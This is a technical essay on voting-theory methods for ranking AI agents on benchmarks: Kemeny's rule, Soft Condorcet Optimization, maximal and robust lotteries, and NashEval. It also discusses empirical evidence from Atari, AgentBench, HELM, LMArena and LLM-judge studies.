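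A reader who uses the entire ranking benefits more. If the coding tasks and the office tasks each produce the same single ranking, combining them also produces that ranking, however many times the evaluator counts each set. But this guarantee applies only when the two sets agree on every place, and such agreement becomes harder to reach as the number of agents grows.

### Computing, checking and copies

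Three agents have six possible rankings, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Cycles cause the difficulty. If every pair of agents has a majority and there are no cycles, the majorities already form the Kemeny ranking.

Checking a result is hard too. Anyone can recalculate the points of a published ranking, but a checker must also establish that no other ranking has more. Boehmer and colleagues cite a proof that this problem is coNP-hard, and they object that outsiders therefore can't easily audit the outcome. For a public leaderboard whose developers have money at stake, this seems to me a bigger problem than the computing time. Baldwin's rule avoids most of it because anyone can follow the eliminations, though ties complicate the check, since an evaluator may have to work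 out which rankings different tie-breaks would allow.

Kemeny's rule is also vulnerable to clones. In round 1 above, A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4 and C beats A by 2, so the rule overrules C's win over A and returns ABC. If A's developer enters two near-copies that finish immediately behind A in every task, ranking A and its copies first means overruling three wins by C, with margins that total 6. Overruling B's win over C sets aside a margin of only 4, so the rule now puts C first, followed by A, its copies and B. Ranked pairs and Schulze are immune to clones, but neither satisfies reinforcement for rankings.

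### Replacing the count with a smooth penalty

Lanctot and colleagues proposed Soft Condorcet Optimization in 2025 as a way to approximate Kemeny's rule for large numbers of agents. It searches over ratings instead of rankings:

1. Give each agent x a rating θₓ within a fixed range, such as 0 to 100. Sorting the ratings gives a ranking.
2. For every task and every pair of agents it compares, charge a penalty of 1 if the ratings put the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The total is the number of disagreements, so ratings that minimise it give a Kemeny ranking. In the pentathlon, ratings of 20, 10 and 30 for A, B and C give CAB and a total of 5.
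3. Replace this all-or-nothing penalty with a smooth one. If a task puts x above y, the penalty is 1/(1 + e^((θₓ − θᵧ)/τ)). It is near 0 when x's rating is well above y's, one half when they are equal, and near 1 when x's is well below. The temperature τ sets how sharply it changes.
4. Calculate how a small change in each rating would affect the total, move the ratings in the direction that reduces it, and repeat. This is gradient descent, and it can use a random batch of results at each step, or a single new result as it arrives.

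The all-or-nothing penalty gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because a small change in a rating usually leaves it unchanged.

Elo uses the same S-shaped curve, but its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. This penalty has no upper limit. If the losing agent is rated five temperature units above the winner, the logarithmic penalty is about 5, while the soft count stays just below 1. A badly predicted upset therefore affects Elo's total penalty much more than that of Soft Condorcet Optimization, which mostly counts upsets.

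The difference can change the winner. Suppose two tasks give the ranking ABC and three give CAB. C beats both rivals by 3 to 2, but A wins seven of its ten pairwise contests and C wins only six, so Elo rates A higher. The soft count is lowest for CAB, and gradient descent found that ranking in all the settings the researchers tried.

### Which guarantees survive?

Lanctot and colleagues prove that any strong Condorcet winner has the maximum allowed rating wherever the total penalty is at its global minimum. Each comparison with a rival contributes the winner's margin multiplied by a penalty that falls as the winner's rating rises. Since all those margins are positive, raising the winner's rating always lowers the total penalty.

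The theorem guarantees Condorcet consistency only in the loose sense that the Condorcet winner is among the winners, not in the strict sense, because other agents may also reach the maximum. In the five-task example, if the allowed range is only one temperature unit wide, the minimum puts both A and C at the top. A wide range avoids that tie, but the researchers note that ties remain possible in general.

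The result also applies only to a global minimum, and gradient descent can stop elsewhere because the total is not convex (bowl-shaped). Another solver can come within a chosen tolerance of the minimum, but it may take exponential time. The researchers also tested a convex penalty, the Fenchel–Young loss, for which gradient descent reaches the minimum under standard conditions. However, this loss weights errors by the number of places involved, and it puts A first in the five-task example.

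Reinforcement holds only for ratings. The penalties add when two sets merge, so a list of ratings that is best for both sets is also best for the merged set. But two sets can produce the same ranking from different ratings, and then this argument doesn't apply. Near-copies of an agent still add their own comparisons.

Experiments are therefore needed to measure how close the approximation comes. The researchers compared it with the exact Kemeny ranking for all 865 profiles with up to ten alternatives in PrefLib, an archive of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. The average share of pairs ordered differently in the two rankings was zero for two or three alternatives and highest, at 4.3%, for six. For ten alternatives it was 2.3%, or about one of the 45 pairs.

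In the full collection of 12,680 profiles, when a Condorcet winner existed, gradient descent ranked it first in 92% to 100% of cases in every size group up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of cases above 500. The solver with the stronger theoretical guarantee did worse in practice, and numerical failures reduced its rate to 66% with five alternatives. An evaluator who needs the Condorcet winner can avoid missing it by checking the margin matrix first, which takes little time.

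The other large test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy among 52,958 people. The researchers fitted rankings to most of the games and predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others, repeating this for 50 random splits. Each seven-player game has 21 pairs, so guessing would get 10.5 wrong on average:

| Method | Pairs wrong per game |
|---|---|
| Fenchel–Young loss | 8.05 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 8.10 |
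| Elo | 8.34 |
| Copeland | 8.34 |
| Plurality | 8.57 |

The improvement over Elo is about a quarter of a pair per game. This may be a slight overestimate, because the first two figures are the low points of test-error curves that later rose. The test shows that the approach works at a scale where Kemeny's rule is infeasible. It is not evidence for Condorcet consistency, because the best method was the one that can pass over a Condorcet winner.

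### Ranking game-playing algorithms

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used the method to judge search algorithms that a language model had helped to write. It compared each new algorithm with 15 established ones on more than 400 games. For each game, AlphaRank, which models how a population of players would switch between algorithms, turned the match results into an ordering, and that ordering counted as one ballot.

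On 360 computer-generated games, the new algorithms had an average rating of 509.0, compared with 499.4 for PUCT, the standard algorithm they started from. Because nearly all ratings fell between 490 and 512 on a scale of 0 to 1,000, Li and colleagues also reported the share of games in which the new algorithm ranked higher. Against PUCT, this share was 70.4%. On 17 games with neural networks, the ratings were 508.9 and 508.1. The share was 52.9%, with a standard error of 8 points, so neither had a clear lead.

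Those shares are easier to interpret than the ratings, which only order the algorithms. The new algorithms outranked one rival, rated 506.8, in 61.5% of the 50 training games and another, rated 502.9, in only 59.6%.

The narrow band also suggests that the theorem does not guarantee this order, though the order may still be correct. On average, the new algorithms outranked every rival in more than half the games of each group. An algorithm that did so within a single tournament would be a strong Condorcet winner, and its rating at the global minimum would be 1,000. Ratings near 509 suggest that the optimisation stopped far from that minimum.

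### Kemeny's ranking as the right answer

Kemeny rankings also serve as a standard for judging other methods. In the active evaluation that Lanctot and colleagues defined in 2026, an algorithm chooses a task and two agents in each round, sees one score for each agent, and updates its ranking. The aim is to get close to the correct ranking with few samples, so the measure is the error averaged over all rounds. An evaluator interested in the top k agents can count how many of them are missing as well as how many pairs are in the wrong order.

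The researchers first generated artificial data from a known true ranking of eight agents, with 50 tasks whose orderings varied around it. They then simulated 57 Atari games from published means and standard deviations for eight agents. No true ranking exists for Atari, so they used the Kemeny ranking of the 57 game orderings. These were the average shares of pairs in the wrong order over 10,000 rounds, with the artificial tasks fairly similar to one another:

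| Method | Artificial data | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Average score went from best to worst, even though the researchers had rescaled every Atari game to the same range. Part of its error may not come from slow convergence, because averaging approaches the order of the mean scores. If that order differs from the Kemeny ranking, more sampling won't remove the difference. Soft Condorcet Optimization has an advantage here because it minimises a smoothed version of the count that defines the Kemeny ranking. The Atari test therefore measures how quickly a method finds that ranking, and it can't show that an evaluator should want it.

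The researchers justify the choice by noting that the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true order under Condorcet's model and that it recovered the known order in their artificial data. It is less clear whether the Atari games fit that model. In 15 of the 57 games, the ordering differed from the Kemeny ranking on at least 8 of the 28 pairs, while a random ordering would differ on 14 on average. If those games reward different skills, there may be no single true order to recover.

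## Lotteries: satisfying both with probabilities

A rule that returns probabilities instead of a full ranking of the agents can satisfy both criteria. The rule that does so is the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in detail in 1984. It gives all the probability to a strong Condorcet winner and divides it among several agents when majorities form a cycle at the top.

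### A game played for margins

Imagine a game in which two players each secretly choose an agent. The player whose agent finished ahead on more tasks receives the margin from the other. With the pentathlon's margins, a player who chooses A wins 3 if the opponent chose B but loses 1 if the opponent chose C. A player may also choose by lottery, picking each agent x with probability p(x). The expected gain against agent y is then the sum of p(x) × δ(x, y) over all agents x.

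A lottery is *maximal* if this expected gain is at least zero against every agent. It then can't lose on average to another lottery either, because its expected gain against a lottery is a weighted average of its gains against single agents. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and linear programming finds one in polynomial time.

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. In the pentathlon, the expected gain against C is −a − b. This is negative unless a and b are both zero, so C gets all the probability. In the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB, every victory has a margin of 1, and the conditions are:

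- against A: c − b ≥ 0
- against B: a − c ≥ 0
- against C: b − a ≥ 0

Together they give c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, so each agent gets one third.

When the margins in a cycle differ, so do the probabilities. Of the nine tasks, four rank the agents ABC, three BCA and two CAB, so A beats B by 3, B beats C by 5 and C beats A by 1. The same calculation gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. In any cycle of three agents, each agent's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

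### Why both criteria hold

Suppose A beats every rival. If a lottery gives any probability to other agents, its expected gain against A is negative, so it isn't maximal. The lottery that always picks A is maximal because all of A's margins are positive. Maximal lotteries are therefore Condorcet consistent in the strict sense.

Population consistency holds because margins add when sets merge, so a fixed lottery's expected gains against each agent add too. If these gains are at least zero against every agent on each of two sets, they are at least zero on the merged set, and the lottery is still maximal.

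The nine-task benchmark that proved the conflict for named winners no longer causes a contradiction:

| Tasks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (six) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Office work (three) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole benchmark | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two parts have no lottery in common, so population consistency requires nothing of the whole.

Like Kemeny's rule, maximal lotteries satisfy the criterion partly because it seldom applies. They guarantee more than other Condorcet rules mainly when they split the probability among several agents, and then the criterion applies only if every agent's share is exactly the same on both sets. For three agents in a cycle on both sets, this requires the three margins to be in the same ratio on each. The criterion also doesn't protect a single agent's share when the sets are combined. In the table, A's probability is one third on one set and 1 on the other,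 but 0 on the combined set.

### Copies and the only rule left

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that only maximal lotteries satisfy both population consistency and a condition on clones called composition consistency. This condition has two parts:

1. Adding clones of an agent leaves the probability of every agent outside the group of clones unchanged. This part alone is *clone consistency*.
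2. The rule divides the group's probability among the clones as it would if it compared only them.

For example, let C′ be a clone of C, and let three tasks give the orderings A B C C′, B C C′ A and C′ C A B. The maximal lottery still gives A and B one third each. C gets the remaining third and C′ gets nothing, because C beats C′ on two of the three tasks.

Random dictatorship picks one task at random and returns the agent that came first on it. Here it gives one third each to A, B and C′. It satisfies clone consistency but violates composition consistency, because it would give C two thirds of the probability if it compared only C and C′. It satisfies population consistency but violates Condorcet consistency, because in the pentathlon it gives A and C two fifths each and B one fifth.

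Clone consistency is useful for leaderboards that admit many versions of one model. When four tasks ranked the agents ABC, three BCA and three CAB, adding two near-copies of A made Kemeny's rule put C first instead of A. With or without the copies, the maximal lottery gives C a probability of two fifths, B one fifth, and A and any copies two fifths in total.

The 2015 theorem describes a set of tasks only by the share that gives each ordering. Brandl and Brandt restate it for finite numbers of tasks, under these background conditions:

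- If two lotteries are acceptable, so is any mixture of them.
- Duplicating every task doesn't change the result.
- With one task and two agents, the agent that lost is not the only result.
- A large enough body of evidence outweighs a small one.
- Whenever several lotteries tie, some single extra task would leave only one.

Their theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of possible agents. With a finite supply, other rules can meet the conditions, although the lotteries they return are still approximately maximal.

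A related theorem replaces composition consistency with clone consistency and the requirement that weak Condorcet winners be among the acceptable results. Among rules with rational probabilities, only maximal lotteries satisfy the theorem's conditions. They are therefore the only option for an evaluator who wants Condorcet consistency, population consistency and protection from clones.

More rules satisfy both criteria if protection from clones is not required. Brandl and colleagues describe one that cubes the margins when there are exactly three agents and otherwise returns the ordinary maximal lottery. On the nine-task cycle, it gives A a probability of 82%, compared with 56% under the ordinary maximal lottery.

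### Thirteen tasks that force a tie

The theorem that no rule naming winners combines population consistency with clone consistency has a proof that shows where such rules fail. Brandl and Brandt use a set of thirteen tasks in which each of the six possible orderings appears twice and ABC appears once more. A beats both B and C by 7 to 6. But the thirteen tasks can also be divided into four parts, and B is a winner on each:

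| Orderings | Why B must be among the winners |
|---|---|
| ABC, BCA, CAB | All three agents are symmetric |
| ACB, BAC | A and C are clones; without C, B ties with A |
| ABC, ACB, BCA, CBA | B and C are interchangeable clones that tie with A |
| ABC, BAC, CAB, CBA | A and B are interchangeable clones that tie with C |

B is then a winner on all thirteen tasks by population consistency, although A beat B. A is a winner too, because the thirteen tasks can also be split into two copies of the cycle, two copies of the reverse cycle and a single ABC.

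The full proof gives five other profiles on which A and B both win. Population consistency implies that they also both win on every mixture of the six profiles. These mixtures fill a solid region in the space of all profiles, so if the evaluator makes enough copies of a mixture from the middle of this region, adding a single task cannot break the tie. This contradicts the last background condition, which is needed because a rule that always names every agent a winner satisfies both kinds of consistency.

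The maximal lottery for the thirteen tasks always picks A. For the first part of the table, the only maximal lottery picks each agent with probability one third, so the parts do not share a lottery that always picks B.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency but not reinforcement. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB form a cycle, and their maximal lottery gives each agent probability one third. The reverse cycle ACB, CBA, BAC has the same maximal lottery. When the two sets of rankings are merged, every pairwise margin is zero, so every lottery is maximal, including one that always chooses A. Under reinforcement, only the lottery common to both sets could be chosen.

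Lanctot and colleagues list maximal lotteries as population consistent. This is correct for the weaker form, but this example shows that it is incorrect under their own definition. The difference can affect a published result, because a program that returns only one maximal lottery might return A alone after returning equal shares for both cycles.

Such ties are rare, and when the number of tasks is odd and no task has ties, there is always exactly one maximal lottery. But merging two odd-sized sets of tasks gives an even-sized set, which may have more than one.

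The conflict returns if an evaluator counts every agent with positive probability as a winner. These agents form the *essential set*. On the nine-task benchmark, A is in this set for each of the two parts but not for the whole. Naming only the agent with the highest probability doesn't avoid the conflict either, because the impossibility theorem covers that rule.

### From a lottery to a ranking

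Lanctot and colleagues use maximal lotteries to rank agents. Their method finds the maximal lottery, puts the agents with positive probability on the top level, removes them, and repeats the process with the rest to fill the lower levels. An agent's score is the number of levels below it plus its probability within its level. In the pentathlon, C scores 3, A scores 2 and B scores 1.

They write that this iteration preserves the guarantees of maximal lotteries. It does preserve Condorcet consistency, since a strong Condorcet winner is always alone on the top level. It also preserves population consistency if the two sets agree on the lottery at every level. Each of these lotteries is then still maximal after merging, although others may tie with it.

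But the claim fails for the ranking that a leaderboard would publish:

| Tasks | A | B | C | Ranking by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ABC, four BCA, three CAB | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | ACB |
| Two ACB, one CAB | 1 | 0 | 0 | ACB |
| All fifteen | 3/11 | 1/11 | 7/11 | CAB |

The probabilities are those of the first round. Both sets give the same complete ranking, yet A loses first place when the evaluator merges the sets. This never happens under Kemeny's rule when each set has a single best ranking.

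The iterated method also violates the version of Condorcet consistency for rankings. On the first twelve tasks, B beats C 9 to 3, but the method puts C immediately above B. An evaluator who uses the method should therefore publish the levels and probabilities along with the order.

### When the mix of users changes

Population consistency protects a lottery that is maximal for every group of users. It doesn't help when the groups disagree. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three models and two groups of voters. Among English speakers, Model 1 beats Models 2 and 3, and Model 2 beats Model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers give the same results except that Model 3 beats Model 1 by 80% to 20%. Pooling their votes gives these maximal lotteries:

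| English share of votes | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |

A shift of two percentage points halves Model 1's probability. Copeland's rule would change just as suddenly, from Model 1 winning alone to a three-way tie, so the sensitivity comes from relying on narrow majorities and is not unique to lotteries.

The researchers measured how often two language groups in the LMArena votes disagree about which of two models is better, drawing each group at random according to its share of the data. The rate was 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs of models, which are not typical. Most of the disagreements were between English and other languages. For instance, Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but non-English groups much preferred Gemini.

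Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries* as a remedy. The evaluator specifies how far the mix of groups might differ from the mix in the data. The rule then finds each lottery's worst expected margin against any rival agent under any of those mixes, and chooses the lottery for which this margin is highest. This is the ordinary maximal lottery if the mix can't change, but if any mix is possible, the lottery has to do well in every group.

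On LMArena, the ordinary lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery for four language groups divided it among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On held-out votes, allowing for larger shifts raised the win rate in the worst-served group and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. It also reduced the gap between performance on those votes and on the data used to compute the lottery from about 6% to 2%.

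This protection has a drawback under both criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every rival on the pooled votes, so a rule that gives other models some probability is not Condorcet consistent for those votes. Robust lotteries guarantee a model first place only if no rival beats it under any allowed mix.

They also violate population consistency, as Khalaf and colleagues prove with an example. Suppose one set of votes might consist of any mix of these two groups:

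- everyone ranks C first, B second and A last
- everyone ranks B first, C second and A last

A second set might mix the first of those groups with one where everyone prefers A to C and B ties with both. For each set, the robust lottery gives B and C one half each. But when the evaluator merges the sets in equal parts, giving B one third and C two thirds is better. The group that prefers C to B may make up all of both sets, so merging doesn't reduce the risk of choosing B. The groups that count against C favour a different rival in each set, so merging weakens their combined effect.

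The researchers respond that population consistency is the wrong requirement when merging two sets can change the worst case. They prove instead that if two sets share a robust lottery, the best worst-case margin on the merged set is at least the weighted average of the two sets' best worst-case margins. This weaker guarantee protects the level of performance but not the choice of agents. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a company that must serve every language group, but it won't satisfy an evaluator who has to explain why two matching reports led to a different joint verdict.

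### A separate lottery for each context

If the evaluator knows the language or type of task before choosing an agent, it can use a different lottery for each. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, propose NashEval, which defines a separate margin game for each context, such as a prompt, task or user group. They interpret the agents with positive probability as the winners for that context.

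In any one context, people have usually compared only a few agents, so data on the other pairs is missing. NashEval first predicts the missing margins. It then corrects these predictions using the errors on comparisons people made and the chance that each comparison would appear in the data. This correction removes the main effect of prediction errors on the lottery. Finally, NashEval trains a model that maps a context directly to a lottery, which avoids solving a new game for every prompt.

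NashEval also adds a penalty to the game. In its common form, the penalty discourages concentrated lotteries and expensive agents. It ensures that there is only one solution and that this solution changes gradually with the margins, which avoids jumps like the one at 50% English speakers.

With the penalty, the lottery no longer satisfies strict Condorcet consistency. Suppose A beats B by 55% to 45%, a margin of 0.1, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared probabilities. The solution gives A 75% and B 25%, so B is among the winners even though A beats it.

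But the penalised lotteries satisfy even reinforcement if the evaluator keeps the penalty fixed and averages the margins when merging. A lottery solves the penalised game if no other lottery does better against it. If the same lottery solves the game for two sets of margins, it also solves the game for their average, and the merged game has no other solution. As before, this guarantee does not extend to the lists of winners that Ma and colleagues read from the lotteries.

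### Picking one agent

An agent's probability in a maximal lottery is not the probability that it is the best agent. On the nine-task benchmark, C gets all the probability because it beats each rival 5 to 4. Under Condorcet's model, with 70% of comparisons correct, C has only a 62% chance of being the best.

A higher probability also doesn't always mean better results. In the fifteen-task example where the iterated ranking failed, suppose B overtakes C on one of the two ACB tasks. B's margin over C rises from 3 to 5, but its probability falls from 1/11 to 1/13, while the probability of A, which beats B, rises from 3/11 to 5/13. A leaderboard that sorted agents by these probabilities could therefore penalise a developer for improving an agent.

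A company that will install one model can use the lottery literally, by drawing an agent at random. Averaged over possible draws, its choice will do at least as well as any fixed alternative in head-to-head comparisons on the tested tasks. But if the lottery came from a cycle, some other agent beats whichever one is drawn. The company also needs to fix the method of drawing in advance, since otherwise it could repeat the draw until its favourite won.

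Brandl and colleagues argue that lotteries are more acceptable when people make the same kind of decision often and when the rule seldom needs to randomise. They cite simulations of elections with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three candidates and 59% with fifty. In other simulations, with up to 30 candidates, maximal lotteries gave a positive probability to fewer than four candidates on average.

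They also point out that the probabilities can represent shares of time or money. This suits a company that can use several models at once. With the lottery from the fifteen tasks, it could send 7 of every 11 requests to C, 3 to A and 1 to B. If future requests resemble the tests, this mixture will, on average, beat each of the three models at least as often as it loses to that model. Because the company doesn't have to choose a single winner, it can satisfy both criteria.

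## What evaluation data show

How often the two criteria conflict in practice depends on how often a scoring rule fails to rank a strong Condorcet winner first, and how often a Condorcet rule fails to rank an agent first overall when that agent won both parts of a benchmark. Published data on the first rate are partial, and there are almost none on the second.

### Fifty-four Atari games

Lanctot and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2023, using eight game-playing programs that are now mainly of historical interest. They compared the programs' average scores on 54 Atari games. Seven were DQN, which learns the value of each possible move, or variants of it. The eighth, A3C, learns differently.

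The researchers applied nine voting rules: plurality, Borda, approval (one point for each of the top three places), Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze, Kemeny, iterated maximal lotteries and the single transferable vote, which eliminates agents with few first places and passes their ballots to the next choice. All nine put Rainbow, one of the DQN variants, first, and Rainbow was also the strong Condorcet winner. No two of the 54 games ordered the agents the same way.

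In Lanctot and colleagues' results, the agents' relative order was nearly the same under every voting rule, apart from the place of A3C. A3C came second under plurality, third under the single transferable vote, and fourth or fifth under the rest. They remark that only A3C changes its relative place, but their full results show that the single transferable vote also reversed two pairs of DQN variants.

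The rules disagreed about first place once the researchers added a human player and an agent that moves at random:

| | First places among 8 | First places among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 19 | 11 |
| The six other DQN agents | 23 | 15 |
| A3C | 12 | 9 |
| Human | – | 19 |
| Random agent | – | 0 |

Plurality and the single transferable vote now both ranked the human first. Yet Rainbow still beat all nine rivals head to head, while the human beat only three (the random agent, DQN and one DQN variant). The human did either very well or poorly, depending on the game. Its 19 wins earned 171 of its 264 Borda points. The other 35 games earned only 93, which means the human beat fewer than three of nine rivals per game on average.

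This result was possible because similar agents split the first places. The seven DQN agents won 26 games between them, more than the human, but Rainbow won only 11 of those. If Rainbow had been the only DQN agent in the field, it would also have won each game where another DQN agent came first and Rainbow was the best of those remaining.

Borda kept Rainbow first, with 384 points to 331 for the runner-up, and put the human sixth. Borda and plurality both satisfy population consistency, but they assign points differently and produced different winners here. An evaluator who insisted on population consistency could therefore still have chosen Rainbow by using Borda.

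### Where Borda and the majority part

AgentBench, which tests language models as agents, produced even less disagreement. It ranked 25 models on eight tasks, such as using a database and shopping on the web. GPT-4 was the strong Condorcet winner and came first under all nine rules, which is unsurprising because it came first on seven of the eight tasks.

The appendix to the 2023 study contains closer contests:

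| Data | Agents | Tasks | Condorcet winner | Borda winner | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 8 | 54 | Rainbow | Rainbow | Rainbow |
| Atari with human and random agent | 10 | 54 | Rainbow | Rainbow | Human |
| AgentBench | 25 | 8 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Prompts for summaries | 7 | 5 | Prompt 6 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 2 |
| HELM, all scenarios | 39 | 39 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 |
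| Adaptive agents, 13 trials | 150 | 46 | Agent 119 (weak) | Agent 12 | Agent 119 |

In the prompt test, a language model summarised descriptions of invented tourist destinations under seven different instructions. Each summary scored points for the questions a reader could answer from it and lost points for length. In pairwise comparisons, prompt 6 beat each of the other prompts on a majority of the five tasks, but prompt 3 won under Borda by 22 points to 21. The published totals imply that prompt 6 came first once, second three times and last once, while prompt 3 came first, second and fourth once each and third twice. Prompt 6 is a small real example of an agent that is ahead on most tasks and far behind on one. How much that last place should count is unclear, because the underlying scores were close.

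The HELM case is weaker evidence of a conflict. The majority winner, code-davinci-002, was not in Borda's top ten, but missing results may explain much of that gap. Some models had no score on some scenarios, and a model earns no Borda points on a scenario where nobody tested it. An evaluator should fill in the missing results before attributing the gap to either criterion.

The adaptive agents came from an internal Google DeepMind leaderboard of programs that learn a new task over repeated attempts. With one attempt, no agent was a Condorcet winner. With two, three, five or eight attempts, agent 20 was a strong Condorcet winner. With thirteen, agent 119 beat 148 rivals and tied with the other one, but ranked only seventh under Borda. The tie made agent 119 only a weak Condorcet winner, so strict Condorcet consistency doesn't apply, but the evaluator would still have had to choose between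 treating it as the winner and ranking it seventh.

The weights given to metrics can affect a ranking more than either consistency criterion. On HELM's core scenarios, with eight metrics as voters, text-davinci-002 was a weak Condorcet winner and also ranked first under Borda. When Lanctot and colleagues counted toxicity five times, and bias and fairness three times each, there was no Condorcet winner at all, and seven of the nine voting rules ranked YaLM first.

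In these datasets, the rules agreed when one agent dominated and disagreed when the leaders were close, when data were missing or when many similar agents competed. Disagreement may also be likely under these conditions in other evaluations, but the datasets are not a random sample, so the table can't show how often it occurs in general.

### Does better prediction favour a criterion?

Lanctot and colleagues also compared rules by how well they predicted new results, using 31,049 Diplomacy games. Copeland had the lowest error. Approval, which gave a point for each of the top two or top three places, also did significantly better than Elo. Plurality was slightly better than Elo, but within the margin of error, and Borda was significantly worse than Elo. They later tested Soft Condorcet Optimization in the same way on the same games.

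The overall pattern of results doesn't support Condorcet consistency, despite Copeland's success. Approval and Borda both satisfy population consistency, yet one did better than Elo and the other did worse. Copeland's advantage over Elo also disappeared in the group's 2025 comparison on the same games, where the two had equal errors.

A better explanation is that people played so few games, about four on average, that most pairs never met. Copeland treats such pairs as tied, so a player's score depends almost entirely on the number of opponents beaten minus the number lost to. Borda counts only opponents beaten. A player who finishes fifth in each of ten games gets 20 Borda points, while one who wins three games and stops gets 18. Under Copeland, if the opponents are all different, the first player has lost to 20 more opponents than they have beaten, and the second has beaten 18 more than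 they have lost to.

An evaluator could fix most of this problem without giving up population consistency by awarding 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3 points for first through seventh place. Points from separate sets of games can still be added together, but finishing in the bottom three now lowers an agent's total. The experiment therefore compared ways of handling uneven participation more than it compared the two criteria.

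Prediction error is also limited as evidence because it covers every pair in a ranking, whereas both criteria, as applied to winners, concern first place. A rule could predict results between mid-ranked agents well and still fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

The choice of error measure can also reverse a comparison. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six language models rank one another's anonymous answers, then combined the six rankings for each question. They compared the results with a ranking based on human votes in Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was formerly known. On a set of general questions, the average agreement was:

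| Rule | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |

Copeland did better than Borda on one measure and worse on the other. The differences were small compared with the variation between questions, which had a standard deviation above 0.3 for every entry.

### How often does a Condorcet winner exist?

Recent comparisons of language models suggest that majority cycles are common but usually occur below first place, so they usually don't prevent Condorcet consistency from applying.

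*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined several tables of head-to-head results between language models. Every table had a Condorcet winner, which the paper's method needs in order to find the best model at the lowest query cost. Many also contained cycles. On image tasks in Chatbot Arena, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model. Below it, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in turn beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

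Lanctot and colleagues had found the same pattern in 33,000 earlier Arena conversations. GPT-4 beat all 19 rivals, while three weaker models formed a cycle with margins of 20, 2 and 2 votes. If two or three voters had changed their minds, that cycle could have disappeared. Each Arena vote also compares only two models, so different people and prompts decide each pair. A cycle may reflect those differences even if everyone has a consistent ordering.

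For a long list of models, theory would predict cycles somewhere in the table. The 2025 paper *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that under random preferences, with at least three voters, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of alternatives grows. The proof divides the alternatives into separate small groups, each with a fixed chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none does shrinks as the number of groups grows. With three voters and three alternatives, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of orderings produce a cycle, or about 6%. A hundred alternatives contain 33 separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 85%. However, a cycle among the 40th, 41st and 42nd models does not affect which model comes first.

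*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a small study, but it is the clearest recent case without a cycle. It tested how well four models judged the firmness of companies' commitments in 253 exchanges between Japanese companies and investors. The researchers varied the instructions, the randomness of the output and the metric, and treated each of the 45 resulting evaluation settings as a voter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the other three models, and Bradley–Terry, Borda and ranked pairs all returned the same ranking.

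Chang and colleagues warn against generalising from this. Their four models were one clear leader and a close group of three, and a larger and more varied field would allow more cycles. All 45 voters also judged the same 253 exchanges, so they provide much less independent evidence than 45 separate tasks would.

### Judges that contradict themselves

A single language model judging answers two at a time can produce a cycle on a single question, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Saari used such an inconsistent voter as a hypothetical, but this inconsistency does occur in automated evaluation. A task with such a cycle doesn't produce a ranking, so it doesn't fit the framework that treats tasks as voters.

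Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions. They chose four groups of three models and asked two judges to compare every pair:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Clear leader, two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
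| Two close, clear last | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The figures are the share of instructions on which the judge contradicted itself. The stronger judge did so most often when the models were hard to separate. The weaker one did so about equally often in every group, perhaps because it couldn't tell the answers apart and relied on irrelevant cues, such as which answer came first. Xu and colleagues tried rewording the judge's prompt using six templates, but *ELSPR* (2025) describes the improvement as limited.

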